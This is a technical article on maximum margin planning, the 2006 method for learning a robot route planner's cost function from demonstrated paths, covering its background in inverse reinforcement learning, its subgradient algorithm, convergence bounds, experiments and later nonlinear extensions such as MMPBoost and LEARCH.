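# Maximum margin planning: how Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learned cost functions from demonstrated plans

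## Costs set by hand and apprenticeship learning before 2006

Maximum margin planning is a method for learning a route planner's costs from examples of the routes a person prefers. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) introduced it in *Maximum Margin Planning* at the International Conference on Machine Learning and tried it on path planning for outdoor robots. Nathan Ratliff and J. Andrew Bagnell were at the Robotics Institute of Carnegie Mellon University, and Martin Zinkevich was at the University of Alberta.

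### Cost maps tuned by hand

A robot that crosses open country usually runs two kinds of software. Perception software turns laser and camera readings into features, which are measured properties of each patch of ground, such as slope, colour or vegetation height. A planner then searches for the route to the goal with the lowest total cost. To connect the two, engineers need a cost function, a rule that converts a patch's features into a single number, with lower numbers for ground the robot should prefer. Applying the rule to every patch gives a cost map, which largely determines where the robot drives.

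Early outdoor robots used a simpler rule, marking each patch of ground as passable or impassable. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) explain in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* that this failed on rough ground because slopes, ditches and bushes fall between the two extremes. Crusher, the six-wheeled robot they worked on, had to choose, for example, how far to push through dense vegetation to avoid a small ditch. The right choice depends on how its operators weigh safety against distance, time and energy, but skilled off-road drivers are poor at stating such preferences in numbers.

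Engineers therefore tuned cost functions by trial and error. They wrote a formula, watched the robot drive (or simulated it), and changed the formula when the robot drove badly. A patch of ground can have dozens of features, many with no obvious bearing on cost. It is hard to say, for example, whether a blue tint makes ground more or less dangerous. Tuning required detailed knowledge of both the perception and the planning software, and it had to be repeated whenever the features changed. Even when a cost function worked, no one could tell whether it was close to the best one available. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009), in *Learning to Search*, call the practice "somewhat of a black art" and estimate that maps made from aerial and satellite data usually took several days of an engineer's time per site. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, adds that the cost function code needed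 more changes and more engineering effort than any other piece of code.

All these accounts come from the group developing a replacement. But Abbeel and Ng (2004) had already reported the same difficulty in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, based on experience with their own robots at Stanford and conversations with engineers in industry.

Some teams made costs easier to set by training classifiers to sort terrain into bush, rock or grass, but someone still had to choose a cost for each class. Others estimated the probability that the robot would cross a patch safely. Silver and colleagues point out that a robot that minimises only risk can never accept a little danger to avoid a long detour.

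### Features, costs and plans

The usual model of these problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (here, positions on the map), actions (moves to a neighbouring position), the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a cost for each state or action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. If actions always have the intended result, the MDP is a graph and the policy is a path through it. Search algorithms such as Dijkstra's or A* can then find the lowest-cost path quickly.

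The simplest cost function is linear, which means it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The cost of a path is then the weighted sum of its feature counts, which are the totals of each feature along the path. Suppose each cell of a small map is either road, which costs r, or grass, which costs g, and a robot has three routes to its goal.

| Route | Road cells | Grass cells | Cost |
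|---|---|---|---|
| Around by the road | 8 | 0 | 8r |
| Cutting the corner | 4 | 2 | 4r + 2g |
| Straight across | 0 | 4 | 4g |

With r = 1 and g = 3, the routes cost 8, 10 and 12, and the planner chooses the road. With g = 1, they cost 8, 6 and 4, and it chooses the route straight across. Its choice changes at g = 2r, where all three routes cost the same. An engineer tuning by hand adjusts g until the robot takes the desired route. A learning algorithm starts with a route that somebody chose and has to find values of r and g that would lead the planner to choose it too.

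### Why copying single actions fails over long routes

An older way of learning from a demonstrator, the person or system the machine imitates, does not use costs. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a vehicle whose small neural network converted camera images of the road into steering angles. This approach works when the current view contains everything the decision depends on. For a robot two kilometres from its goal, whether to pass a bush on the left may depend on what lies behind the next hill. An engineer would have to encode those distant consequences in the features of the present position, which is most of the work that learning was meant to save.

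Small errors also compound. Suppose a learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in situations like those the demonstrator met. A single mistake can take the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went, where the training examples offer no guidance and every later decision may be wrong too. An error at the first of T decisions can thus spoil all T, an error at the second can spoil T − 1, and so on. In the worst case the total is roughly T²ε/2 mistakes, compared with about Tε if errors did not compound. With an error rate of 1% and 100 decisions, that is around 50 mistakes instead of one. Bagnell states that growth of order T²ε is unavoidable in general for this kind of learning. A classifier can agree with the demonstrator on most steps and still never reach the goal, and one that Ratliff and colleagues trained for comparison in 2006 produced poor routes.

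### Inverse reinforcement learning

Planners already handle long routes well, so the alternative is to keep the planner and learn only its costs. This idea goes back at least to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when a given linear controller is optimal for some cost function, and solved the problem for systems with a single input. Engineers call this problem inverse optimal control. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought it to MDPs as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the task is to find the cost or reward function behind given optimal behaviour.

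The problem is ill-posed, because many cost functions explain the same behaviour. If r and g are both zero in the example above, every route has zero cost, so any demonstration fits perfectly. Excluding zero does not help much, because a demonstrator who goes around by the road shows only that g is at least 2r. Both g = 3r and g = 300r satisfy this, but on another map the higher value would send the robot on long detours to avoid a single cell of grass.

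Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by choosing, among the functions that make the observed policy optimal, one that separates it as far as possible from other policies, which they could compute by linear programming. This heuristic does not guarantee that the chosen function is the demonstrator's own. More data of the same kind would not guarantee it either, since Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. For a class of problems in which the optimal policy is partly random, they show how to recover the reward up to a constant by observing the same demonstrator under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the learner must also assume some model of how behaviour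 follows from preferences, and that for people the true relation is very complex.

### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem by seeking only a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator under the true cost function, which the learner never sees and does not have to recover.

Their setting is an MDP in which each state s has k features φ(s), each between 0 and 1. The demonstrator's true cost is w\*·φ(s) for some unknown weights w\* whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Costs further in the future count for less, by a factor γ < 1 per step. The feature counts of a policy π are the expected discounted sum

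μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

and the expected cost of the policy is w\*·μ(π). Abbeel and Ng wrote rewards; in terms of costs, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Average the discounted feature counts over the demonstrations to estimate the demonstrator's counts, μ_E. Pick any starting policy and compute its counts, μ₀.
2. Find weights w, of length at most 1, that make the demonstrator cheaper than every policy found so far by the largest possible amount t. That is, maximise t subject to w·μ_j ≥ w·μ_E + t for every earlier policy j.
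3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise solve the MDP with w as the cost, add the cheapest policy to the list, compute its feature counts and return to step 2.

Each policy is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Step 2 finds the direction in which the demonstrator's point lies furthest beyond all the others, and step 4 finds the policy that lies furthest along that direction. The amount t is a margin, as in a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Abbeel and Ng noted that support vector software can carry out step 2. When t falls to ε, the demonstrator's point lies within ε of some weighted average of the points found.

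Matching feature counts is enough because costs are linear. If a policy π has counts within distance ε of the demonstrator's, then

|w\*·μ(π) − w\*·μ_E| = |w\*·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w\*‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 · ε.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 also have length at most 1. The argument holds whichever weights are the true ones, so the learner does not need to know them. The demonstrator does not have to be optimal either, but the guarantee is only relative to the demonstrator's performance, so a learner that matches the counts of a bad driver will drive about as badly.

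Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after at most a number of rounds of order

k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1−γ)ε)),

and that, to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Neither bound grows with the number of states, which matters for large maps. The second is still very cautious. With 15 features, 95% confidence and a tolerance equal to a tenth of the largest possible total cost, it asks for about 19,000 demonstrations. If the true cost is not quite linear in the features, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest error in the linear approximation.

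The algorithm produces a list of policies. For any weights, at least one policy on the list has a cost at most ε higher than the demonstrator's, but which one depends on the weights, which are unknown. Abbeel and Ng proposed two ways to choose a policy. A person can inspect the policies and pick one, or the robot can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make the average feature counts match the demonstrator's.

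A random draw can satisfy the guarantee without resembling the demonstration. Suppose the demonstrator in the small map cuts the corner, crossing 4 road cells and 2 grass cells. A robot could instead toss a fair coin to choose between the road (8 road cells, 0 grass) and the straight line (0 road, 4 grass). Its average counts, and so its expected cost, would match the demonstrator's for any r and g, but it would never cut the corner. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell objected that infinitely many mixtures can match the same counts, and that the behaviour they produce can differ wildly.

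The experiments were small. On simulated grids of 128 by 128 cells, where 30% of moves failed, the algorithm approached the demonstrator's performance with far fewer example trajectories than methods that copied actions. The comparison somewhat favoured the algorithm, because the true rewards were linear in the features by construction and one of the rival methods acted at random wherever it had no example. In a motorway simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style that aimed to hit other cars. After 30 rounds, the researchers inspected the learned policies and chose one for each style. Each chosen policy recognisably reproduced the demonstrated style, though it matched some features more closely than others. For example, the nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32%.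 The researchers could not score the policies against a true reward, because nobody had written one down for these styles.

### Margins for structured prediction

Abbeel and Ng's margin t is the same for every rival policy, however much that policy differs from the demonstrator's. Research on structured prediction, the prediction of objects with many linked parts instead of single labels, supplied a margin that varies. Taskar, Guestrin and Koller (2003), in *Max-Margin Markov Networks*, worked on tasks such as reading handwritten words, where neighbouring letters help to identify one another. They required the correct reading to outscore each wrong one by a margin proportional to the number of wrong letters. An eight-letter word has 26⁸ possible readings, about 209 billion, and each adds a constraint. Because both the score and the error count are sums over single letters and neighbouring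 pairs, Taskar and colleagues could replace all these constraints with a quadratic program (the minimisation of a quadratic function under linear constraints) whose size grows only in proportion to the length of the word. *Learning Structured Prediction Models* (Taskar, Chatalbashev and colleagues, 2005) extended the approach to predictions that require solving a combinatorial optimisation problem, such as finding the best matching between pairs of items, and learned parameters for which the solution reproduces the correct answers. *Structured Prediction via the Extragradient Method* (Taskar, Lacoste-Julien and Jordan, 2005) gave a more scalable algorithm that does not need the quadratic program. A route across a map also has many linked parts, since each cell must connect to the next, and finding the lowest-cost route is a combinatorial problem that planners already solve.

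## How the 2006 paper learns a cost function

Ratliff and colleagues applied the varying margin to routes. Their method looks for a single set of feature weights with which an ordinary planner, run on any of the training maps, returns a route close to the demonstrated one. The robot can then use the same weights on maps that have no demonstrations.

### Maps, demonstrated paths and losses

Each of the n training examples consists of a map, a demonstrated path across it and a loss. The map is an MDP without costs, in which every state-action pair (s,a) has a feature vector φᵢ(s,a). For an outdoor robot, the features form a stack of maps of the same area, showing elevation, slope and vegetation. The examples may come from different places and have different starts and goals. They share only the weights w, which turn features into costs.

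The vector fᵢ(y) holds the feature counts of a plan y on map i, and the plan's cost is w·fᵢ(y). When actions have uncertain results, fᵢ(y) holds expected counts, and the demonstrator may supply a whole policy instead of a path.

The loss Lᵢ(y) measures how far a plan y departs from the demonstrated plan yᵢ. The simplest version counts the cells that the planner visits and the demonstrator did not. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing this count, so that the loss rises gradually with distance from the demonstrated path. A route one cell from the drawn line then counts as almost correct, which helps when the drawing is imprecise. In an MDP with uncertain outcomes, the loss can instead penalise choosing a different action from the demonstrator's in states the demonstrator reached. The method works with any non-negative loss that is the sum of a separate loss ℓᵢ(s,a)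 for each state and action along the plan.

### The margin constraints

The learner seeks weights for which the demonstrated plan is cheaper than every alternative by at least the alternative's loss:

w·fᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ w·fᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(y), for every example i and every plan y on its map.

A route with a loss of 10 must therefore cost at least 10 more than the demonstrated route, while a route with a loss of 0.5 needs to cost only 0.5 more. A fixed margin would require the same gap for both, which is often impossible for near copies of the demonstration. On a wide road, for example, a path one cell to the left of the demonstrated one crosses ground with the same features, so it costs the same under any weights. With a smoothed loss, the required gap is almost zero for that path but still large for a path through a swamp.

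The constraints alone do not determine the weights. If the demonstrated plan has even a slightly lower cost than each alternative, multiplying all the weights by a large enough number will satisfy any margin. The learner therefore looks for the weights with the smallest squared length, ‖w‖², that satisfy the constraints. Minimizing this length makes the result depend on the units of the features. In 2009 Ratliff and colleagues noted that a feature with ten times the range of another tends to dominate, because a small weight on it changes costs as much as a large weight on the other.

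Often no weights satisfy all the constraints. The demonstrator may have wandered, or the features may not record what the demonstrator was avoiding. Each example therefore gets a slack variable ζᵢ, an amount by which its constraints may fall short at a price. The full problem is to minimise

(λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ζᵢ

subject to w·fᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ w·fᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(y) + ζᵢ for every i and y. The constant λ sets how much the learner will violate the constraints to keep the weights small. The 2006 paper also allows squared slacks, which punish one large violation more than several small ones, and a factor for each example that stops long paths from outweighing short ones. Its experiments used both. The formulas here leave them out, as Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007), in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, later did for simplicity.

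### One planning problem per map

Nobody could list these constraints for a real map. A path that has to go 20 cells east and 20 cells north, without ever turning back, can already do so in about 138 billion ways. But if the inequality holds for the plan that makes its right-hand side smallest, it holds for all the others too. One constraint per example is enough:

w·fᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ min over y of [w·fᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(y)] + ζᵢ.

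Both the cost and the loss are sums over steps, so the expression in brackets is the total cost of y on a map where each step costs w·φᵢ(s,a) − ℓᵢ(s,a). Finding the minimum is ordinary planning on that altered map, which Ratliff and colleagues call loss-augmented planning. Subtracting the loss lowers the cost of bad steps during training, making it harder for the learner to give the demonstrated path the lowest cost. If that path still has the lowest cost on the altered map, its cost on the original map is lower than that of every other path by the required margin.

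The remaining constraint contains a minimum, which standard optimisation software does not accept. Linear programming offers a way around this. Introduce for each map i a number vᵢ(s) for every state s, set it to zero at the goal, and require for every state and action that

vᵢ(s) ≤ w·φᵢ(s,a) − ℓᵢ(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) vᵢ(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. These inequalities make vᵢ(s) a lower bound on the loss-augmented cost of getting from s to the goal. Its largest possible value at the start is exactly the cost of the cheapest loss-augmented plan. The constraint on the demonstrated path then becomes w·fᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ vᵢ(start) + ζᵢ, and the software chooses w, ζ and v together. The result is a quadratic program with one constraint per example plus one for each state and action on each map, instead of one for each possible path.

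Although compact by comparison, this program is still large. A map of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with eight moves from each cell adds about eight million constraints and a million unknowns, and there may be dozens of maps. Many path-planning problems are too large for a general solver to store. Ratliff and colleagues point out that solving the program is at least as hard as solving a single MDP by linear programming, which is usually much slower than running a specialised planner. In a workshop paper of the same year, *Subgradient Methods for Maximum Margin Structured Learning*, they judged a direct solution intractable in practice.

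### The objective and its subgradient

The way out is to keep the planner and remove the constraints. Slack costs something, so at the optimum each ζᵢ is no larger than it has to be, and equals the amount by which its constraint would otherwise fail. Substituting that amount into the objective leaves a function of w alone:

R(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ { w·fᵢ(yᵢ) − min over y of [w·fᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(y)] } + (λ/2)‖w‖².

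Each term in curly brackets is the cost of the demonstrated plan minus the lowest loss-augmented cost of any plan. It cannot be negative, because the demonstrated plan is one of the candidates in the minimum and has zero loss. If there is only one alternative route, with loss L, the term is zero when that route costs at least L more than the demonstrated one, and otherwise equals the shortfall. This is the hinge loss of a support vector machine, which the objective extends from two choices to all the routes on a map.

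The term also limits how badly the planner can do on the training maps. Let ŷ be the route the planner returns for ordinary costs, with no loss subtracted. It costs no more than the demonstrated route, so

Lᵢ(ŷ) ≤ Lᵢ(ŷ) + w·fᵢ(yᵢ) − w·fᵢ(ŷ) ≤ ζᵢ.

The second inequality holds because ζᵢ is the maximum of the middle expression over all routes. Reducing the slack therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the planner's route. The loss would be hard to minimise directly because it stays constant as the weights change, then jumps when the planner switches routes. The bound is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

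It does have kinks, at weights where two loss-augmented plans tie. The gradient does not exist there, so the method uses a subgradient, a vector g such that R(w′) ≥ R(w) + g·(w′ − w) for every w′. To find one, let yᵢ\* be the cheapest loss-augmented plan at the current weights. Away from a kink, a small change in w leaves yᵢ\* the cheapest, so the minimum changes at the same rate as the cost of that one plan, which is fᵢ(yᵢ\*). The cost of the demonstrated plan changes at the rate fᵢ(yᵢ), and the last term of R contributes λw. Together these give

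g = (1/n) Σᵢ [fᵢ(yᵢ) − fᵢ(yᵢ\*)] + λw.

At a kink, any of the tied plans can serve as yᵢ\*. Apart from λw, the subgradient is the difference between two sets of feature counts, the demonstrator's and those of the loss-augmented plan. Cells that both paths cross cancel out. Moving the weights against g makes features more expensive if the planner's route has more of them, and cheaper if the demonstrator's has more. (If the slacks are squared, each example's difference is also multiplied by twice its current violation, so the worst-fitting examples pull hardest.)

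### The algorithm

The training procedure needs the examples, a value for λ, a sequence of step sizes αₜ and a number of rounds T.

1. Set all the weights to zero.
2. On each map, compute the cost of every step from the current weights and subtract the loss.
3. Run the planner on each of these loss-augmented maps to get yᵢ\*.
4. Add up the features along yᵢ\* and along the demonstrated path yᵢ, and compute g from the differences.
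5. Replace w by w − αₜg.
6. If the new weights break any restriction on the costs, move them back to weights that satisfy it.
7. Return to step 2 until T rounds have passed, then output w.

On a new map, the robot computes costs from w and plans as usual, without the subtraction used in training. Each training round calls the planner once per map and does not depend on how the planner works. *Maximum Margin Planning* lists A\*, Dijkstra's algorithm and general MDP solvers as suitable, since each minimises a cost over paths. The step sizes are fixed in advance and often shrink in proportion to 1/t or 1/√t, where t is the round number. The objective can go up on some rounds.

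Step 6 matters because A\* needs every cost to be positive. If a loop on the map had a negative total cost, a robot could keep lowering the cost of its path by repeating the loop. When all features are non-negative, a simple fix is to set any negative weight to zero. This projection moves w to the nearest point in the allowed set, but it still permits costs of exactly zero. A stricter option is to require w·φ ≥ b for the features φ of every step on the training maps, where b is a small positive number. There are too many of these conditions to satisfy exactly at once, so the algorithm repeatedly picks the one that w violates most and moves w just far enough to meet it, by adding (b − w·φ)φ/‖φ‖². This approximate projection is sufficient if it never moves w further from any allowed point. During training, the planner uses the lower, loss-augmented costs, so b must be large enough to keep costs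 positive after the loss is subtracted.

The same method lets an engineer add knowledge that the demonstrations lack. For example, a constraint can require one kind of ground to cost at least twice as much as another. The engineer can also replace ‖w‖² with the squared distance from an initial guess at the weights, or assign a high loss to steps known to be bad, which forces a large margin against them.

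### A road-and-grass example

Suppose a demonstrator reaches a goal over 4 road cells, although a shortcut crosses only 2 grass cells. The shortcut has a loss of 2, one for each cell off the demonstrated path. The features count road and grass cells, so the demonstrated route has counts (4, 0) and the shortcut has (0, 2). The regulariser is off (λ = 0), the weights start at (1, 1) and the step size is a constant 0.1.

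At first the road costs 4 and the grass 2. Subtracting the loss lowers the grass's cost to 0, and the planner chooses it. The subgradient is (4, 0) − (0, 2) = (4, −2), so the weights become (1, 1) − 0.1 × (4, −2) = (0.6, 1.2). Now both routes cost 2.4. Subtracting the loss still makes the planner choose the grass, so the same step is applied again and gives (0.2, 1.4).

| Weights (road, grass) | Road route | Grass route | Grass route minus loss | Violation |
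|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (0.6, 1.2) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| (0.2, 1.4) | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the last row, the road's cost is lower by exactly 2, as the constraint requires. Without the loss, the method would be a form of the perceptron, an older algorithm that corrects its weights only when its prediction is wrong. The method could then have stopped at (0.6, 1.2), where the two routes tie and the robot might take either.

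At (0.2, 1.4), the loss-augmented routes have equal costs. If the planner returns the road, the subgradient is zero and the weights don't change. If it returns the grass, another step gives (−0.2, 1.6), which makes the road cost negative. Setting the negative weight to zero gives (0, 1.6). The road route's cost is then lower by 3.2, which is more than the constraint requires.

Negative costs can arise however ties are broken. With a small positive λ, the learner looks for the shortest vector w for which the grass route costs 2 more than the road route. Without restrictions on the costs, the answer is (−0.4, 0.2), so each road cell the robot crosses lowers the total cost of its route. If each cell must cost at least 0.1, the answer becomes (0.1, 1.2). In this example, the minimum cost chosen by the engineer sets the cost of road, and the demonstration determines only how much more grass must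 cost.

### How the method differs from apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produces a list of policies that applies to only one MDP. A policy that specifies which way to turn in each cell of one map can't be used on another. The weights the algorithm finds could be reused, but each policy on the list has different weights, and the guarantee does not cover using them in other MDPs. Ratliff and colleagues wanted to train on many maps with different starts and goals and then plan on new ones, so their algorithm returns one weight vector fitted to all the examples together.

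That vector normally gives one deterministic plan per problem, whereas apprenticeship learning may need a random mixture. In 2009 Ratliff and colleagues argued that mixtures are hard to avoid when matching counts, because on real problems there is almost never an optimal policy that matches the demonstrator's counts. People are rarely optimal, and the MDP is the engineer's simplified model of the world they act in.

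Learning from a single plan can fail, as it does on the earlier map with three routes. The demonstrator cut the corner, at a cost of 4r + 2g, rather than taking the road at 8r or the straight line at 4g. The corner route always costs the average of the other two, so no values of r and g make it cost less than both, and the margin constraints cannot all hold. If both alternatives have the same loss, the violation is smallest when all three routes tie, and the regulariser then pushes both weights towards zero, or as low as the floor on costs permits. The demonstration therefore gives the learner no information about the cost of grass. Maximum margin planning and apprenticeship learning would both need another feature that distinguishes the corner route in order to reproduce it.

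Ratliff and colleagues likened the difference between the two approaches to the difference between generative and discriminative learning. A generative method models the process that produced the data, and a discriminative method learns only to predict outputs from inputs. In their view, matching feature counts suits a learner who believes that the demonstrator is acting near-optimally in an MDP and that the counts can nearly be matched. They said maximum margin planning makes no assumption about whether such an MDP or reward exists. It uses the MDP to define which routes are possible, and is meant to mimic the demonstrator's choice among them.

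The comparison somewhat overstates what Abbeel and Ng assumed, since their guarantee does not require an optimal demonstrator, only a true cost that is at least nearly linear in the features. Maximum margin planning does not need a true cost because it measures success by the loss, which the engineer defines.

In exchange, it gives up Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that the learner's expected cost will be close to the demonstrator's whatever the true weights are. A low loss doesn't ensure this, because a route that leaves the demonstrated path for a single cell has a loss of 1 whether that cell is harmless gravel or the edge of a cliff. On the three-route map, a planner that always takes the road has a cost of 8r, which is higher than the demonstrator's cost of 4r + 2g whenever g is below 2r.

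The two aims are still related. Bagnell calls them "surprisingly closely tied" and notes that methods which imitate successfully can also provide guarantees about the demonstrator's reward, if there is one. Suppose, for example, that true costs are never negative, that no cell costs more than C, and that the loss is the number of cells on the planner's route that are off the demonstrated path. If the route visits no cell twice, the part it shares with the demonstration costs at most as much as the whole demonstration, and each other cell adds at most C. The route's cost therefore exceeds the demonstrator's by at most C times the loss. This bound is useful when the loss is small and no cell has a very high cost, but C depends on the true costs, which the learner never observes.

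## Guarantees, experiments and field robots, 2006 to 2009

A small loss on the training maps is useful only if training can find the weights that achieve it. In 2006 Ratliff and colleagues proved two theorems about training, one for a fixed set of maps and one for a robot that receives a correction after every map.

### Convergence on a fixed set of maps

The first theorem concerns a constant step size α. Because a step can raise the objective, the proof follows the distance between the current weights wₜ and the best weights w\*. It assumes that α is at most 1/λ and that no subgradient in a region around the minimum is longer than some constant C. Then

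‖wₜ − w\*‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w\*‖² + αC²/λ.

A step against the subgradient g changes the squared distance to w\* by −2αg·(wₜ − w\*) + α²‖g‖². The regulariser (λ/2)‖w‖² makes the objective strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as a fixed quadratic, so g·(wₜ − w\*) is at least (λ/2)‖wₜ − w\*‖². Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − αλ and adds at most α²C². The added terms form a geometric series whose sum never exceeds αC²/λ.

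An error converges linearly if it shrinks by a constant factor each round. Here it does so only until the weights are within about C√(α/λ) of the best weights, w\*. With λ = 0.01 and α = 1, the first term halves about every 69 rounds, but the weights may stay 10C away from w\*. Cutting the step size α to 0.01 reduces that distance to C but raises the halving time to about 6,900 rounds. Steps that shrink as r/t, for a positive constant r, take the weights to the minimum, but convergence is slower than linear.

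### Learning from one correction after another

In the online setting, the robot sees a new map in each round, plans a path with its current weights and then learns which path the demonstrator wanted. It takes one subgradient step, of size 1/(iλ) in round i. The theorem assumes that the feature vector of each state has length at most 1, and that some w\* satisfies every margin constraint on every map. The total loss of the robot's paths over n rounds then obeys

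Σᵢ Lᵢ ≤ (1 + ln n)/λ + nλ‖w\*‖².

Raising λ lowers the first term and increases the second. Ratliff and colleagues set λ = √(1 + ln n) / (‖w\*‖√n), which makes both terms equal to ‖w\*‖√(n(1 + ln n)). The total is therefore at most

2‖w\*‖√(n(1 + ln n)).

They left out the factor of 2 in both the 2006 and 2007 versions of the theorem. The slip does not affect the rate. Total loss grows only slightly faster than √n, so the average loss per map tends to zero. For ‖w\*‖ = 1, the bound on that average falls from 0.47 after 100 maps to 0.064 after 10,000. However, choosing λ this way requires knowing n and ‖w\*‖ in advance.

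Ratliff and colleagues stressed that the bound does not grow with the size of the planning problem. They credited the varying margin, since a loss that treated all wrong paths as equally bad would give a much weaker bound. But the assumption about features is too weak for long paths. Suppose the first map has two routes of ten cells each, one on road and one on grass, and each type of ground has its own feature, equal to 1 in cells of that type. The demonstrator takes the road. Weights of 0 for road and 1 for grass satisfy the margin, so with λ = 1 the bound on the first round's loss is 2. A learner that starts with zero weights scores both routes equally, so it may choose the grass and incur a loss of 10. A bound of this form needs a limit on the sum of features along a whole path. Dividing features and losses by path length would provide one.

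In *(Approximate) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (2007), Ratliff and colleagues gave a bound that doesn't require perfect weights. If the best available weights violate some constraints, the new bound adds those violations to the right-hand side. The robot's average loss then approaches, at worst, the average violation of the best fixed weights. This average violation can be well above the loss those weights would incur, because a violation is only an upper limit on the loss.

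They also derived a bound for new maps. If T training examples come independently from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected loss on the next example is no more than

(average violation during training) + √((2/T) ln(1/δ)).

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.077. The bound applies to the average of the weights over all rounds, not to the final weights. Unlike most earlier bounds for structured prediction, it does not grow with the logarithm of the number of linked parts. It does require independent examples, a strong condition for maps that neighbouring tiles of one satellite image would not meet.

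On large problems, engineers often have to use planners that find good routes but not the best ones. Ratliff and colleagues showed that such a planner yields an approximate subgradient, and that following approximate subgradients with relative error γ multiplies the bound on average loss by at most 1/(1 − γ), or about 1.11 for γ = 0.1. As they acknowledged, the two results use different notions of approximation, so combining the results does not give a guarantee for a robot with an approximate planner.

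### The 2006 experiments

The experiments in *Maximum Margin Planning* used the fixed-set version of the algorithm, with A\* as the planner on a grid where each cell has eight neighbours. In the first experiment, Ratliff and colleagues divided the colours of a satellite image into five classes and added blurred copies of the resulting maps, so that each cell's features also described its surroundings. They drew a single path along a road, trained on it, and ran the planner on a separate part of the image, where it followed the roads. They then kept the features and algorithm the same but trained on a path that stayed among the trees, and the planner's routes stayed among the trees too.

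The second experiment used laser readings from a helicopter. The features included the mean and spread of elevation, reflectance and colour in each cell, along with measures of local shape. On terrain not used in training, the planner's routes often matched the demonstrator's. Where they differed, the planner's routes still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

Ratliff and colleagues tried two other methods on the laser data. One was a classifier that used the same features, plus the distance and direction to the goal, to predict which neighbouring cell to enter next. It typically chose correctly 70% to 85% of the time, yet its paths matched the demonstrations poorly. This fits the earlier argument about compounding errors. If mistakes were independent, a classifier with 85% accuracy would get 20 steps in a row right only about 4% of the time.

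In the other method, a trainer labeled regions as low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned costs from those labels. The trainer knew how the planner worked, could revise the labels after seeing results, and had already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning. The regression's maps looked reasonable, but the routes planned on them were significantly worse.

Ratliff and colleagues quantified little of this. Their main measurement is a graph of loss on held-out data, in which maximum margin planning ends with a lower loss than the regression. For the classifier, they reported only that the loss was much larger. They did not compare their method with Abbeel and Ng's or with a hand-tuned cost function, and no robot drove the routes. The experiments show that a few drawn paths can teach a planner a recognisable preference, but they do not show how reliably this works.

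### Costs that are not linear in the features

The linear cost function soon proved to be a serious limitation. Later in 2006 Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, trained a planner on a greyscale aerial image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. In a large uniform patch, the image and its copies have the same brightness, so a linear cost can only rise or fall steadily with brightness. It cannot give mid-grey roads a lower cost than both dark trees and bright fields. The best linear cost map was almost uniform, and the planner drew nearly straight lines to the goal.

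Their remedy, MMPBoost, builds new features during training. It fits linear weights and runs the loss-augmented planner. It then labels the cells on the planner's path +1 and those on the demonstrated path −1, and trains a small decision tree to tell them apart. The tree's output on every cell becomes a new feature, and the process repeats. On the greyscale image, the first learned feature largely detected roads. MMPBoost also outperformed the linear method with extra features hand-designed for the imagery.

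They also applied MMPBoost to data from a large outdoor robot's onboard sensors, using 301 examples from several kilometres of driving by remote control. In each example, they took the next 10 metres of the driven path as the route the operator intended. After a few rounds, the average loss fell below that of a cost system engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. However, MMPBoost started from those engineers' feature maps, and the comparison appears to use the same 301 examples for training and scoring.

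*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a rival method, criticizes how MMPBoost picks features. MMPBoost's classifiers use only the demonstrated path and the current best path, so they can miss how a new feature affects other parts of the map.

In 2009 Ratliff and colleagues introduced LEARCH ("learning to search"), a simpler method that they found converged faster and to better solutions. LEARCH learns the logarithm of the cost, s(φ), and plans with the cost exp(s(φ)). Each round trains a regression to be positive on the features of the loss-augmented path and negative on those of the demonstrated path, then adds a small multiple of it to s. Adding to s multiplies the cost by a positive factor, so the cost stays positive without the projection step that the linear method needs.

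Exponentiation also widens the range of costs. A planner may need to treat a cliff edge as hundreds of times worse than a road. A linear cost can do that only if the features vary enough, while the regulariser penalises large weights. With an exponential, a difference of 4.6 in s makes one cell cost 100 times as much as another. When s is linear in the features, LEARCH also rescales each update according to the features along the two paths, which removes the dependence on the features' units.

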